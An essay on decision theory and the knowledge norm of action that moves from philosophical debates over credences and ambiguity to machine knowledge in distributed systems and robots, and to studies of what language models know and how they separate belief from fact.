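Pettigrew tests the norm on decisions such as whether to adopt a child, where you can't know beforehand how much you will value being a parent. You could ask existing parents. In his invented figures, 10% of them value it at 10, 60% at 3 and 30% at −12. If you used these percentages as your credences, becoming a parent would have an expected utility of 0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 − 0.3 × 12 = −0.8.

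According to Moss, these credences aren't knowledge. You also belong to narrower groups, such as adoptive parents or parents with lots of family nearby, and the figures for those groups may be very different. You can't ignore them when so much is at stake, though you could in a low-stakes choice, such as between Marmite and Vegemite.

Pettigrew replies that your credences aren't even justified if you realise that these groups matter and can't rule out that their figures differ. Suppose you see one of two identical twins in a supermarket and believe that it is Craig, although you know you can't tell him from Charlie. Your belief isn't justified, even if it is Craig. So we can explain without mentioning knowledge what is wrong with relying on the crude statistics.

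You could do better by estimating how your own characteristics change the figures and including your uncertainty about this in your credences. Pettigrew thinks these credences could be justified. They still might not be knowledge, because a characteristic you have never thought about could matter. But if that prevents knowledge, then when the stakes are high you will never know that rain in the next ten minutes is at least 50% likely, because you don't know everything that affects the weather.

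You can still act on a vaguer content that you do know. At worst, you know only that the probability of rain is between 0 and 1. A range that wide is almost useless, yet the norm can require you to ignore a good estimate in favor of it.

Pettigrew also denies that probabilistic knowledge is an ideal we should always try to get closer to. Suppose you have a justified belief that rain is at least 50% likely. You could look for evidence that would turn this belief into knowledge, or evidence that would justify believing that rain is at least 90% likely but not give you knowledge of this. The second seems more useful if you are considering an expensive precaution that is worth taking only when rain is more than 80% likely. This seems to be his best objection, since it applies even if probabilistic knowledge is easy to get.

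### A credence on the border

Mueller and Ross (2017) object in *Knowledge Dethroned* that a credence can guide a rational choice even when it is too fragile to be knowledge. In their main example, which Rich (2021) sets out in *The key to the knowledge norm of action is ambiguity*, Elvis is deciding whether to buy an umbrella to protect his blue suede shoes.

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the umbrella | −20 | −20 |
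| Do nothing | −50.01 | 0 |

The two acts are equally good if the probability of rain is 20/50.01, or about 0.39992. Elvis's credence in rain is 0.4, which is also the evidential probability. Doing nothing therefore has an expected utility of −20.004, and he should buy the umbrella.

Many philosophers think that knowledge has to be safe, meaning that you couldn't easily have been wrong in a similar situation. Nobody can weigh evidence about the weather to within a ten-thousandth. Elvis's evidence could easily have made rain 39% likely, and he would still have had a credence of 0.4. So he doesn't know that rain is likely enough to make the umbrella worth buying. Mueller and Ross conclude that it can be rational to act on a credence that isn't knowledge.

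Suppose you can pay 0.50 for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains and nothing otherwise. If the probability of rain is P, your expected gain is P − 0.50. Your credence in rain is 0.51, so you expect to gain 0.01 and should buy the ticket. But if your judgement about rain could easily be wrong by 0.05 in either direction, all you know is that the probability is between 0.46 and 0.56. Your expected gain could then be anything from −0.04 to +0.06, so you don't know that the ticket is worth buying.

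A defender of the knowledge norm could say that you should act on this interval instead of on 0.51. Mueller and Ross consider a rule under which an act is permissible if it is best for at least one probability in the interval. You may then buy the ticket or refuse it. They object that the rule doesn't settle what you should do, and that somebody could exploit you by trading with you repeatedly.

Suppose someone offers you the ticket for 0.55. You may buy it, because buying would be better if the probability were 0.56. Then they offer to buy it back for 0.47. You may sell it, because selling would be better if the probability were 0.46. You have lost 0.08 and no longer have a ticket. After ten rounds you will have lost 0.80, although the rule permitted every trade and you learned nothing new about the weather. Philosophers call this a money pump.

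The rule only permits these trades, so you could refuse them, but it doesn't explain why you should refuse. Pettigrew notes that orthodox decision theory can be just as permissive about a single choice, if your evidence justifies any credence in the interval. But once you pick a credence, you have to act on it. If you picked 0.56, you would buy the ticket for 0.55 and then refuse to sell it for 0.47. The permissive rule lets you act on one probability when you buy and another when you sell.

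A stricter rule avoids the money pump by permitting an act only if it is best for every probability in the interval. But at a price of 0.50, neither buying nor refusing meets this condition, so you would have no permissible option.

### Ambiguity

Rich argues that Elvis's case is a problem for the knowledge norm only if Elvis doesn't know the relevant probability and should maximise expected utility using 0.4. She thinks that however we fill in the details, one of these two claims becomes hard to accept.

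If Elvis has just read on a reliable weather website that rain is 40% likely, he may well know this, and he should buy the umbrella on that basis. If he has only looked at the sky, it is more natural to say that he thinks rain is about 40% likely, which gives ordinary expected utility theory no precise probability to work with. He could still insist on exactly 0.4, but his evidence doesn't warrant that precision. Rich denies that he would be acting properly if he relied on that figure, and she doubts that he would have an excuse, since he could have relied on something vaguer that he knew.

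Economists call it ambiguity when an agent knows only a range of probabilities, and risk when it knows the probabilities but not the outcome. Daniel Ellsberg made the distinction famous in 1961. In one of his examples, you can draw a ball from an urn with 50 red balls and 50 black ones, or from an urn with 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever colour wins. No single probability explains this, because red and black in the second urn can't both be less than 50% likely.

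Rich thinks supporters of the knowledge norm should argue that if expected utility theory requires a number that people don't know, that is a reason to use a different decision theory. This argument won't persuade someone who doesn't already accept the norm, but it is a good reply to Mueller and Ross, who set out to show that the norm is false.

Even when you know only probabilities, you may be unable to tell whether the strongest thing you know is that the probability is between 0.46 and 0.56 or between 0.45 and 0.55, and this could affect what you should do. Rich notes that I. J. Good had already discussed the worry that such limits aren't sharp. But if you act on the first interval and do know that the probability lies in it, you are acting on knowledge, though you may not know that it is the strongest knowledge you have. Similarly, in the clock problem, you could follow a rule without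 being able to tell that you were following it.

### Best and worst cases

Rich uses meta-utility theory, which she developed with Simon Grant and Jack Stecher, to show how an agent could choose with such an interval. For each act, you find the lowest and highest expected utilities consistent with what you know. A meta-utility function U then combines the two numbers into one. If both are x, then U(x, x) = x, so the theory agrees with expected utility theory whenever you know the probabilities.

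The theory has four axioms. Your preferences must be complete and transitive, you must prefer an act that does better in every state, and your preferences must satisfy a technical continuity condition. The fourth axiom, which is the important one, is that if an act's lowest and highest expected utilities are both at least as high as another act's, you must like it at least as much. For example, you should prefer an act worth between 5 and 100 to one worth between 4 and 95. You can't reject it on the grounds that its true value is probably near 5 while the other's is probably near 95, because the theory assumes you have no such information. Grant, Rich and Stecher prove that your preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if you choose as if you were maximising some meta-utility function.

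The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed one simple function in 1951. You give the worst case a fixed weight α between 0 and 1, and the best case gets the remaining weight:

U = α × worst + (1 − α) × best

For the ticket, this is α × (−0.04) + (1 − α) × 0.06 = 0.06 − 0.10α. Refusing is worth 0.

| Weight on the worst case | Value of buying the ticket | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | Buy |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | Buy |
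| 0.6 | 0 | Either |
| 0.8 | −0.02 | Refuse |
| 1 | −0.04 | Refuse |

So you may buy the ticket if the weight is 0.6 or less. With a weight of 1, you consider only the worst case, as in an older rule by Abraham Wald.

Once you have a weight, the money pump no longer works. With a weight of 0.6, the ticket is worth exactly 0.50 to you. You won't buy it for more than that or sell it for less, so nobody can profit by trading it back and forth with you.

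A fixed weight can also seem too cautious. Rich points out that someone who followed Wald's rule would take a certain million dollars over an act whose expected value was somewhere between slightly less than a million and ten trillion. She prefers a rule of Ken Binmore's, which multiplies the two values instead of adding them:

U = worst^α × best^(1 − α)

Under Binmore's rule, the better the worst case is, the less you worry about it. But the rule works only with positive utilities, and its verdicts can depend on where you put zero. In orthodox decision theory the zero point is arbitrary, so anyone who uses Binmore's rule has to justify their choice of zero.

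### What fixes the weight?

Rich thinks the weight is a matter of taste. Two people could have the same knowledge and value money in the same way, but one might buy the ticket because her weight is 0.5 while the other refuses it because his is 0.8. On Rich's view, neither would be irrational.

This changes knowledge-based decision theory more than it may seem. In the version based on P(p | K), the prior and your knowledge fix the probabilities, so your tastes affect only how much you value each outcome. In Hurwicz's rule, your tastes also set the weight, which works much like a probability. With a weight of 0.5, you value the ticket as if rain were 51% likely, and with a weight of 0.8, as if it were 48% likely. Mueller and Ross could say that a preference now has the same effect as the credence of 0.51, which wasn't good enough to act on.

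Rich could reply that nobody expects preferences to be knowledge. A weight also isn't quite the same as a credence. Suppose a second ticket pays 1 if it doesn't rain, and you know that the probability of dry weather is between 0.44 and 0.54. With a weight of 0.8, the rain ticket is worth 0.48 to you and the dry ticket 0.46, so you would refuse to buy either for 0.49. Someone with a single probability for rain would have to value the two tickets at a total of exactly 1.

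Yet the two tickets together always pay 1. If you judged them separately, you would refuse both and miss a certain gain of 0.02. With a weight of 0.3, you would value them at 0.53 and 0.51, so you might pay up to 1.04 for the pair. The two values add up to 1 only if your weight is 0.5, and then you are maximising expected utility with a credence of 0.51.

You can avoid paying too much by considering what you already own. If you had the rain ticket, buying the other would guarantee you 1, so with a weight of 0.3 you would pay only 0.47 for it. But if your weight were 0.8 and you didn't know that a second offer was coming, you could still refuse both tickets, one after the other. This is a real drawback of caution, though much less serious than a money pump.

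The width of the interval matters as well as the weight. Moss thinks that more reference classes can become relevant as the stakes rise, so you may know only that the probability of rain is between 0.36 and 0.66. Your expected gain from the first ticket would then range from −0.14 to +0.16, and you should buy it only if your weight is about 0.53 or less. The interval also depends on which facts you use. Rich imagines Elvis combining a half-remembered forecast from a week ago with a grey sky and his experience of Memphis. In the later paper *Knowledge in real-world contexts* (2023), Rich argues that deciding which knowledge is relevant is a bigger open problem than how to respond to uncertainty.

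Taste is also a doubtful basis for choosing for someone else. Pettigrew describes a doctor who knows that a treatment cured 98% of patients in a trial and made the other 2% much worse. According to Moss, she may not know that her own patient has a 98% chance of recovery, because he might belong to a group with different results. If she has to act on an interval of probabilities, it is hard to see why his treatment should depend on how much she dislikes ambiguity. She could use his attitude to ambiguity instead, but he may not have one, and the theory has no rule for that case.

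Schulz suggests a way to avoid choosing a weight. He thinks that reliance comes in degrees, and that you need knowledge only when you rely on something fully, meaning you ignore the possibility that it is false. When you buy the ticket because of your credence of 0.51, you rely on rain only partially, so you don't have to know that it will rain or that it is 51% likely. This seems closer to how people ordinarily think about such bets, and it keeps the knowledge norm for deleting columns. But Schulz still needs some other standard for credences, since a man who was only 90% sure that Martians were conspiring against him could also have a reason, from his own point of view, to buy tin foil.

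## Programs designed to act on what they know

Philosophers disagree about what it takes for a person to know something. Computer scientists who design networks and robots often avoid this dispute by defining what a machine knows in terms of the information it has stored.

### What a machine knows

Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi set out the standard definition in a 1995 book, and Moses explains it in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (2016). Each agent has a local state, which is the information it can use to choose its next action, such as the contents of its memory. A global state is a snapshot of everything relevant at one moment, including every agent's local state and any messages in transit. A run is a complete history of global states, and a system is the set of all possible runs.

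An agent knows a proposition at some moment in a run if the proposition is true at every moment, in every run of the system, when the agent has the same local state. Its knowledge set is therefore:

K(w) = {w′ : the agent's local state in w′ is the same as in w}

A machine can be simple and have no thoughts or feelings, yet still have this kind of knowledge. Moses applies the definition to the switch of a bedside lamp. When the switch is off, it knows that the lamp isn't lit. When it is on, it can know that the lamp is lit only if there is no run in which the bulb has burned out. The definition is useful for describing what information reaches each part of a system, whatever the parts are made of.

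What a machine knows also depends on which other runs are possible. Suppose Alice sends Bob a message at time 1 and he receives it at time 2. If messages always take exactly one step, Alice knows at time 2 that he has it. If the system includes runs in which messages get lost, she doesn't know, even though this one arrived. So we have to decide which runs the system includes before we can say what anyone in it knows.

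### Acts with preconditions

Moses uses this definition to prove a connection between knowledge and action. For example, a bank might allow its cash machines to pay only customers with good credit. Alice has good credit, but the machine can't communicate with the bank, so it refuses to pay her. The rule requires only that her credit be good, but the machine can't be sure that paying her follows the rule unless it knows that her credit is good.

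If p is true whenever an agent does a certain act, in every run of the system, and the agent's local state determines whether it does the act, then the agent does the act only when it knows p. Moses calls this the Knowledge of Preconditions principle. If the agent did the act without knowing p, there would be another point at which it had the same local state and p was false. It would do the act there too, because its local state determines whether it does, and this contradicts the assumption that p is true whenever it acts.

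Moses's principle resembles Hawthorne and Stanley's rule that you should treat something as a reason for acting only if you know it. But the principle is a theorem about machines that never break a given requirement, and it doesn't determine which requirements to impose. Rain isn't a precondition for taking an umbrella, so someone can take one when rain is only 40% likely without violating the principle.

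One of Moses's examples is a legal system that jails only guilty people. The theorem implies that the judge or jury must know someone is guilty before jailing him. Because this requirement has no exceptions, a jury could never punish the randomly chosen prisoner from the yard, however likely he was to be guilty.

Fagin and his colleagues also studied knowledge-based programs, which contain instructions of the form "if you know p, do a". An ordinary computer can't run such a program directly, because a test for knowledge has to be turned into a test of something in the machine's memory. Moses says designers have to make sure that an agent gets the knowledge it needs and can detect when it has it.

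Suppose four agents in a row each start with a number, and Agent 1 has to print the largest. Agent 1 has 75, and Agent 2 reports that it has 100. From this alone, Agent 1 doesn't know that 100 is the largest, because Agent 3 might have 150. The message "100" is enough if each agent waits to hear from the one behind it and then passes on only the larger of that number and its own. If agents instead pass on larger numbers as they hear of them, and each message takes one step, Agent 1 has to wait until time 3, when any larger number would have reached it.

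The instruction "If you know the largest number, print it" is right in both designs, but Agent 1 has to check for different things in each. What Agent 1 knows depends partly on the programs the other agents are running, so a designer has to consider the whole system to determine what an instruction like this requires an agent to check.

### Belief states

A robot planning several steps ahead also has to track how its knowledge will change. Many planning programs do this with a belief state, which in its simplest form is the set of states the robot might be in. Lobo, Mendez and Taylor, in *Knowledge and the Action Description Language A*, describe a robot that has to replace the bulb in a halogen lamp. If the lamp is on when the robot screws in the new bulb, the heat will destroy the robot's circuits. The robot doesn't know whether the switch is on, so its belief state contains both possibilities.

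| | Switch on | Switch off |
|---|---|---|
| Change the bulb now | Robot burns out | Bulb replaced |
| Check the switch, turn it off if necessary, then change the bulb | Bulb replaced | Bulb replaced |

If checking has no downside, the second plan weakly dominates the first. The robot can determine this before checking because it can work out what it would know after each possible result.

If B is the current belief state, the program updates it in two ways:

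After an act a: B′ = {the result of doing a in w : w is in B}

After an observation o: B′ = {w in B : the robot would observe o in w}

Observing something can remove states, as when the robot looks at the switch. An act with an unpredictable result can add states, as in Lobo and colleagues' example of tossing a coin, where each state in B leads to two states in B′.

Despite the name, a belief state of this kind contains exactly the states compatible with what the robot knows. Lobo and colleagues assume that the robot's knowledge may be incomplete but is always correct. If the belief state includes the actual state at the start, and the program has an accurate model of its acts and sensors, neither update can remove it. The states in the belief state are then the columns of a knowledge-based decision table. In a more detailed version, the program also keeps a probability for each state and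 conditionalises on each observation.

### Three squares and two breezes

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* uses a game called the wumpus world to show why a program needs these probabilities. An agent explores a grid of 16 squares, some of which contain deadly pits. The game also has a monster, the wumpus, which doesn't matter here. According to Molloy's *Probabilistic Reasoning* (2019), a pit causes a breeze in every adjacent square, and each square except the starting square has a 0.2 probability of containing a pit.

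The agent starts at [1,1], where there is no breeze. It then visits [1,2] and [2,1] and feels a breeze in both. The unexplored squares next to these are [1,3], [2,2] and [3,1]. A pit in [2,2] would explain both breezes. A pit in [1,3] would explain only the breeze in [1,2], and a pit in [3,1] would explain only the breeze in [2,1].

There are eight ways to place pits in these three squares. What the agent knows rules out the three that leave a breeze unexplained, namely no pits, a pit only in [1,3] and a pit only in [3,1]. Five remain:

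| Squares with pits | Prior probability | Probability given what the agent knows |
|---|---|---|
| [2,2] only | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128 | 0.55 |
| [2,2] and [1,3] | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 | 0.14 |
| [2,2] and [3,1] | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032 | 0.14 |
| [1,3] and [3,1] | 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.032 | 0.14 |
| All three | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 | 0.03 |

Each of the three squares has a pit in some of these states and not in others, so the agent doesn't know whether any given one is safe. A program whose only instruction is "if you know that a square is safe, go there" would have no new square to explore. A caption in *Details of the wumpus world calculations* (2020), a university handout, describes the agent as stuck.

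A pit is more likely in [2,2] than in [1,3] or [3,1]. The five priors add up to 0.232, and those of the three states with a pit in [1,3] add up to 0.072. The probability of a pit in [1,3] is therefore 0.072/0.232, or about 0.31, and by symmetry it is the same for [3,1]. For [2,2] it is 0.2/0.232, or about 0.86. *Uncertainty*, the set of slides for the textbook's chapter 13, gives the same figures.

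Suppose that reaching a safe square is worth 10, falling into a pit is worth −15 and staying put is worth 0. Going to [1,3] has an expected utility of about 0.69 × 10 − 0.31 × 15 = 2.2, and going to [2,2] about −11.6, so the agent should try [1,3] or [3,1]. If falling into a pit were worth −100, even [1,3] would have an expected utility of about −24, so the agent should stay where it is.

The agent doesn't need to know the exact prior to see that [2,2] is the worst choice. If each square independently has the same probability x of containing a pit, then given the breezes:

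P(pit in [1,3]) = x(2 − x) / (1 + x(1 − x))

P(pit in [2,2]) = 1 / (1 + x(1 − x))

For any x less than 1, x(2 − x) is also less than 1, so [1,3] is safer than [2,2]. If x were 0.5, the probabilities of a pit would be 0.6 in [1,3] and 0.8 in [2,2]. An agent that knew how the pits were placed but not how common they were could therefore know which squares to prefer, though it might not know whether to move at all.

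### Why the mixed case can't arise

In the mixed case, what you know leaves open both the good case and the mixed case, but in the good case you can rule out the mixed one. Machine knowledge can't have this structure. If a machine in the mixed case can't rule out the good case, its local state is the same in both, so it can't rule out the mixed case when it is in the good case either. Machine knowledge sets always form a partition because they group cases by local state.

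If a robot has the same local state in the good case and the mixed case, it has the same knowledge set and the same decision table in both. If its local states differ, it has information that distinguishes the cases, so it isn't odd for it to choose differently. The New Evil Demon intuition therefore can't conflict with the theory, as long as we count two situations as seeming the same to a machine when its local states match.

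Partitions also remove some other problems. A machine whose knowledge forms a partition always knows when it knows something, so Schulz's requirement of higher-order knowledge would add no columns to its table. And by Geanakoplos's theorem, free information can never make it expect to do worse.

The drawback is that the machine may know very little. *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (Moses and Shamo, 2013) gives the example of a car with a warning light for low brake fluid. If the light always works and is off, the driver knows that the fluid is above the critical level. But if the light isn't fully reliable, she can't tell whether she has enough fluid or has too little and a broken light. By the definition, she then doesn't know that she has enough even when the light is working, though most people would say that she does in that case.

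If a designer's model of the system included every conceivable fault, the machine would know almost nothing about its surroundings. Designers therefore leave some faults out of the model. Those faults can still happen, so what the machine counts as knowledge may be false.

### A robot with a broken sensor

Dutant's example is about a person, but we can adapt it for a robot that has to fetch a bottle of water. A sensor in the basement and another in the garage each report whether there is a bottle in that room. The designer assumes that the sensors never fail. If both report a bottle, the robot's model contains only the state with bottles in both rooms, so its decision table has one column and it may go to either room.

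The garage sensor jams while reporting a bottle, and then somebody takes the bottle away. The robot's local state is the same as before, so it uses the same table and may go to the garage. By the designer's definition, it still counts as knowing that the bottle is there.

Machine knowledge is factive only if the actual run belongs to the system, and here it doesn't. The robot's table leaves out the actual state. In the ordinary sense of "know", we might say the robot knows about the basement bottle, because that sensor works, but is wrong about the garage.

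The designer could add a jammed garage sensor to the model. The table below compares the two models with what we would ordinarily say the robot knows.

| | Columns when the garage sensor works | Columns when it has jammed and the bottle is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Model without jamming | Both bottles | Both bottles |
| Model with jamming | Both bottles; basement only | Both bottles; basement only |
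| Ordinary knowledge | Both bottles | Both bottles; basement only |

Under the first model, the robot may go to either room in both cases. Under the second, it should always go to the basement. Under the ordinary notion of knowledge, it may go to the garage when the sensor works but not when it has jammed. No program that depends only on the sensor reports could do this, because the reports are the same in both cases.

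Weatherson's distinction between a criterion of rightness and a deliberation procedure still allows a philosopher to use the last row to judge the robot's choice afterwards. But a designer has to write one program for both cases, so she needs to know how likely the sensor is to jam, and the last row gives her no way to use that information.

### When the algorithm says "yes"

*Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* (Halpern and Pucella, 2005) studies what an agent learns from a source that is sometimes wrong. Each agent has a knowledge algorithm, which answers "yes", "no" or "?" when asked whether the agent knows something. An algorithm is sound if its "yes" and "no" answers are always correct.

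They also use knowledge algorithms to deal with an idealisation in the standard definition of knowledge. A program that has stored 1,000,003 counts as knowing that the number is prime, because it is prime in every state. But the program may still have to work this out. It could use Michael Rabin's test, which picks a random smaller number and does a quick calculation with it. If the stored number is prime, the test always returns "yes", so a "no" proves that it isn't prime. If the number isn't prime, the test still returns "yes" up to half the time, so a "yes" is only evidence that it is prime.

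Another example is a robot with a distance sensor that is correct half the time, one unit too low a quarter of the time and one unit too high a quarter of the time. When asked whether the wall is at most 10 units away, the algorithm outputs "yes" if the reading is 10 or less.

| Actual distance | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| 9 or less | 1 |
| 10 | 3/4 |
| 11 | 1/4 |
| 12 or more | 0 |

A "yes" rules out a distance of 12 or more, but not 11. If the robot responded to a "yes" by deleting every column in which the wall is more than 10 units away, it could delete the actual state.

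Halpern and Pucella call an algorithm (α, β)-reliable if it returns "yes" with probability at least α when the proposition is true and at most β when it is false. They measure how strongly a "yes" supports the proposition by a weight of evidence, which is at least α/(α + β). The distance algorithm is (3/4, 1/4)-reliable for this question, so the weight of a "yes" is at least 3/4.

This weight isn't the probability that the proposition is true, which also depends on the prior. If the probabilities of "yes" are exactly α and β, Bayes' rule gives:

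P(p | "yes") = α × P(p) / (α × P(p) + β × (1 − P(p)))

Suppose the garage sensor is (0.999, 0.001)-reliable in this sense, and the robot is fetching water for the desert trip. Arriving with a bottle is worth 1, and leaving without one is worth −1,000.

| Prior probability of a bottle in the garage | Probability after "yes" | Expected utility of relying on the garage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9999 | 0.89 |
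| 0.5 | 0.999 | −0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | −89 |

If the only alternative is to cancel the trip, which is worth 0, the robot should rely on the garage when the prior is 0.9 but not when it is 0.5 or 0.01. The sensor and its answer are the same in all three rows, so an instruction like "if the sensor says yes, treat the bottle as known to be there" would not account for the different priors.

When there is no prior, Halpern and Pucella suggest working backwards. If you need a probability of at least 0.9 before you act, a "yes" from this sensor is sufficient as long as you are willing to assume a prior of at least 0.01. You still need a prior, but a rough one can be enough.

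Repeating a test can help only if its errors are independent. A composite number has less than a one in a million chance of passing 20 runs of Rabin's test with fresh random numbers. But suppose one garage sensor in 1,000 is permanently jammed on "yes" and the rest are perfect. If the garage is empty, the probability of 100 "yes" readings in a row from its sensor is 1 in 1,000, the same as for a single "yes", so the other 99 readings provide no further evidence.

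A designer can also store each answer in the robot's local state, which Halpern and Pucella mention as another way of modelling a sensor. The robot then knows that the garage sensor returned "yes", whether or not the sensor has jammed. If K contains this fact instead of the claim that the bottle is there, P(p | K) is the same in the good case and the mixed case. This is like limiting a person's evidence to what she seems to remember, though it is much easier to account for the answers of two sensors than for a lifetime of memories.

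This protects the robot only from faults that its designer included in its model. If the garage sensor works but somebody has filled the bottle with petrol, a robot whose model has no state for petrol will still go to the garage.

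## What language-model agents know

A robot's designer can list the states in its model and work out which ones each sensor reading rules out. Nobody can do that for a language-model agent, such as an assistant that searches the web and books train tickets. The agent is built around a language model, a program that has learned from a huge amount of text to predict how a text will continue. The model stores what it has learned in billions of numbers, called weights, and no weight stands for a particular state of the world.

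Several things could still serve as a language model's knowledge set. They include the facts people can recover from its weights, the text in its context window (such as the user's instructions and the results of searches or other tool calls), and the claims it asserts consistently however the question is worded. None of these counts as knowledge by itself, because user messages and web pages can be false, and a model trained on thousands of repetitions of a popular misconception may assert it consistently.

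Moses's definition of machine knowledge would be much stricter. The agent would know only what is true in every possible situation where it has the same weights and text. If the railway's website is ever out of date, an agent that looks up a train would know what the page shows but not that the train is on time. An agent that knew so little couldn't leave much out of its decision table.

### Definitions of knowledge for a model

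In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) adapt five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. They count a model as believing a proposition if its confidence in the proposition is high compared with the alternatives. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) instead define knowledge by how a model answers questions. They distinguish knowledge from encoding, which only requires that the fact is somewhere in the weights.

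| Definition | Condition on the model | Must p be true? |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | It believes p and whatever follows from p, and nothing that contradicts p | Yes |
| Justified true belief | It believes p, and people can at least partly reconstruct a rationale | Yes |
| Knowledge bank | Its store of knowledge includes p | No |
| Intellectual virtue | It believes p purely because it aims at the truth | Yes |
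| Prediction | It probably has true beliefs about p and p's relevant consequences | Only probably |
| Encoding | It completes p correctly in a passage like the ones it learned from | Yes |
| Robust recall | It usually gets each of several different questions about p right | Yes |

Fierro and colleagues attribute the knowledge-bank definition to Williamson and read him as making truth relative to the agent. This seems to be a mistake, since Williamson holds that you can only know what is true. In their survey, 84% of philosophers disagreed with the definition, but we can learn little about his view from that.

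The paper illustrates how the definitions differ with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. When questioned, the model answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that platypuses lay eggs and mammals don't, which together imply that platypuses aren't mammals. It therefore doesn't know that platypuses are mammals by the true-belief definition. It does know this by the justified definition, because it could explain step by step why a platypus counts as a mammal despite lacking some of the usual features. It also knows this by the prediction definition, since "mammals don't lay eggs" is right about nearly every mammal.

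The experts in the survey didn't agree either. Of the 105 people who replied, about half were philosophers and a third were computer scientists. When asked whether language models now know anything, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, while 31% of the computer scientists said no and 34% said yes. They were answering in 2024 about the models of that time, but a better model wouldn't settle which definition of knowledge to use.

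Calderon and colleagues' definitions are easier to apply. They start with a fact from Wikipedia and collect eight answers to each question about it. A question's grade is the share of its answers that are correct, leaving aside any that the grader can't classify:

g(q) = correct / (correct + incorrect)

The model encodes the fact if g(q) is above 0.5 for at least one of two tasks that repeat the original passage up to the missing detail. It knows the fact if g(q) is above 0.5 for all four differently worded questions about it, two of which reverse the order of the things the fact connects.

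Both definitions require the answer to be true, or at least to match Wikipedia, but neither requires much reliability, since five right answers out of eight are enough. An agent usually answers once, so it could "know" a fact in this sense and still have a 3 in 8 chance of acting on the wrong answer. Such knowledge would be a poor reason to remove a state from the decision table when a mistake could be dangerous, as on a trip across the desert.

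If a definition of knowledge requires truth, somebody also has to check the answers. Calderon and colleagues could check them because they had chosen the facts, but the agent has no answer key, so it is in the same position as the robot with the jammed sensor.

### The same fact under different questions

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models from the GPT, Gemini and Gemma families on 2,150 facts. The strongest, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, encoded 95–98% of them. But these models couldn't recall 25–33% of the facts without writing out reasoning first. Obscure facts were much harder to recall than popular ones, though the models had encoded almost as many of them. Reversed questions were harder too. A model might answer that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail to name Oasis when asked which famous band played its first gig there.

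Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, describe a man with the same trouble. Jack's neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. If you ask Jack how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she is the person in 23-H, but if you ask him who lives in 23-H, he can't come up with her name. Since he can answer only one of the questions, it would be wrong to say simply that he has this information or simply that he lacks it.

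Elga and Rayo's solution is an access table, which lists the information an agent can use for each task. They write about people, but they don't tie the rows to any particular mental machinery, and they want the tables to allow comparisons between creatures built in very different ways. So we can draw one up for a model:

| Task | Information available for it |
|---|---|
| Say where Oasis played their first gig | It was at the Boardwalk |
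| Say which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk | Nothing relevant |

The agent should use the row for its present task to choose what to do. In the probabilistic version of the theory, it maximises expected utility with the credences in that row.

Suppose an agent has to caption a photo of the club. Naming the right band is worth 10, and naming the wrong one is worth −10. Searching the web first always gives the right name but subtracts 1, so it is worth 9. If we put everything in the weights into a single knowledge set, the agent should write "Oasis" immediately, which is worth 10. But the row for this task contains nothing about Oasis. If the agent's best guess has a 0.3 probability of being right, guessing is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4, so it should search.

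The agent could also try to remember the name before searching. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Rayo and Elga apply expected utility to the choice of what to attend to next in a train of thought. A language model can make a similar choice by writing out some reasoning before it answers. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, this let models recover 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly. Suppose reasoning lowers the payoff by 0.2 and works half the time, and the agent searches whenever it fails. Reasoning first is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 9 − 0.2 = 9.3, slightly more than searching immediately. But that assumes the agent can tell whether it has remembered the right name. If it writes down whatever name it comes up with, and is wrong half the time, reasoning first is worth −0.2.

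Goldschmidt describes Elga and Rayo's view as one on which rational action depends on accessible knowledge, but Elga and Rayo allow "information" to be false. In one of their examples, a witness confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups but helps a police artist draw a fat man without a beard, so at least one row of her table must be wrong. To get a knowledge-based theory, we would have to keep only the entries that the agent knows.

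We also have to decide how many rows the table needs. If every wording of a question has its own row, the table just lists the model's answers and explains nothing. If there are too few rows, it predicts answers that the model doesn't give. Elga and Rayo want a balance. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks that dividing information into fragments is too crude, since people can often put two or three facts together but not seven or eight. He suggests that the general difficulty is retrieving information in the format a task requires. This fits the reversed questions, where the models had no trouble picking out the right answer in a multiple-choice test.

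### Knowledge, belief and fact

An agent that works for someone often has to know what that person believes. To warn a user that she has the wrong departure time, for example, it has to know both the right time and that she believes a different one. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, a test of whether language models can separate knowledge, belief and fact. It puts each of 1,000 statements, half of them false, into 13 kinds of question, for a total of 13,000 questions.

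In one task used by Suzgun and colleagues, the user states a belief and then asks about it: "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The answer is yes, whether or not X is true. GPT-4o answered correctly 98.2% of the time when X was true, but only 64.4% of the time when X was false. The researchers also found that the 15 models they tested had a weak grasp of the principle that knowledge requires truth.

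The published version of the study covered 24 models. These included o3-mini, Claude 3.7, Llama 3.3, Gemini 2 Flash and DeepSeek R1, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify users' erroneous beliefs*. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports that the newer models, from GPT-4o onwards, judged over 91% of plain statements correctly. But they were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one.

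The newer models were much more accurate on false beliefs when the believer was a third person, such as Mary (95%), than when it was the user (62.6%), according to *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth and belief* (Dolan, 2025). So these models could represent a false belief, but they often failed to do so when the question began with "I".

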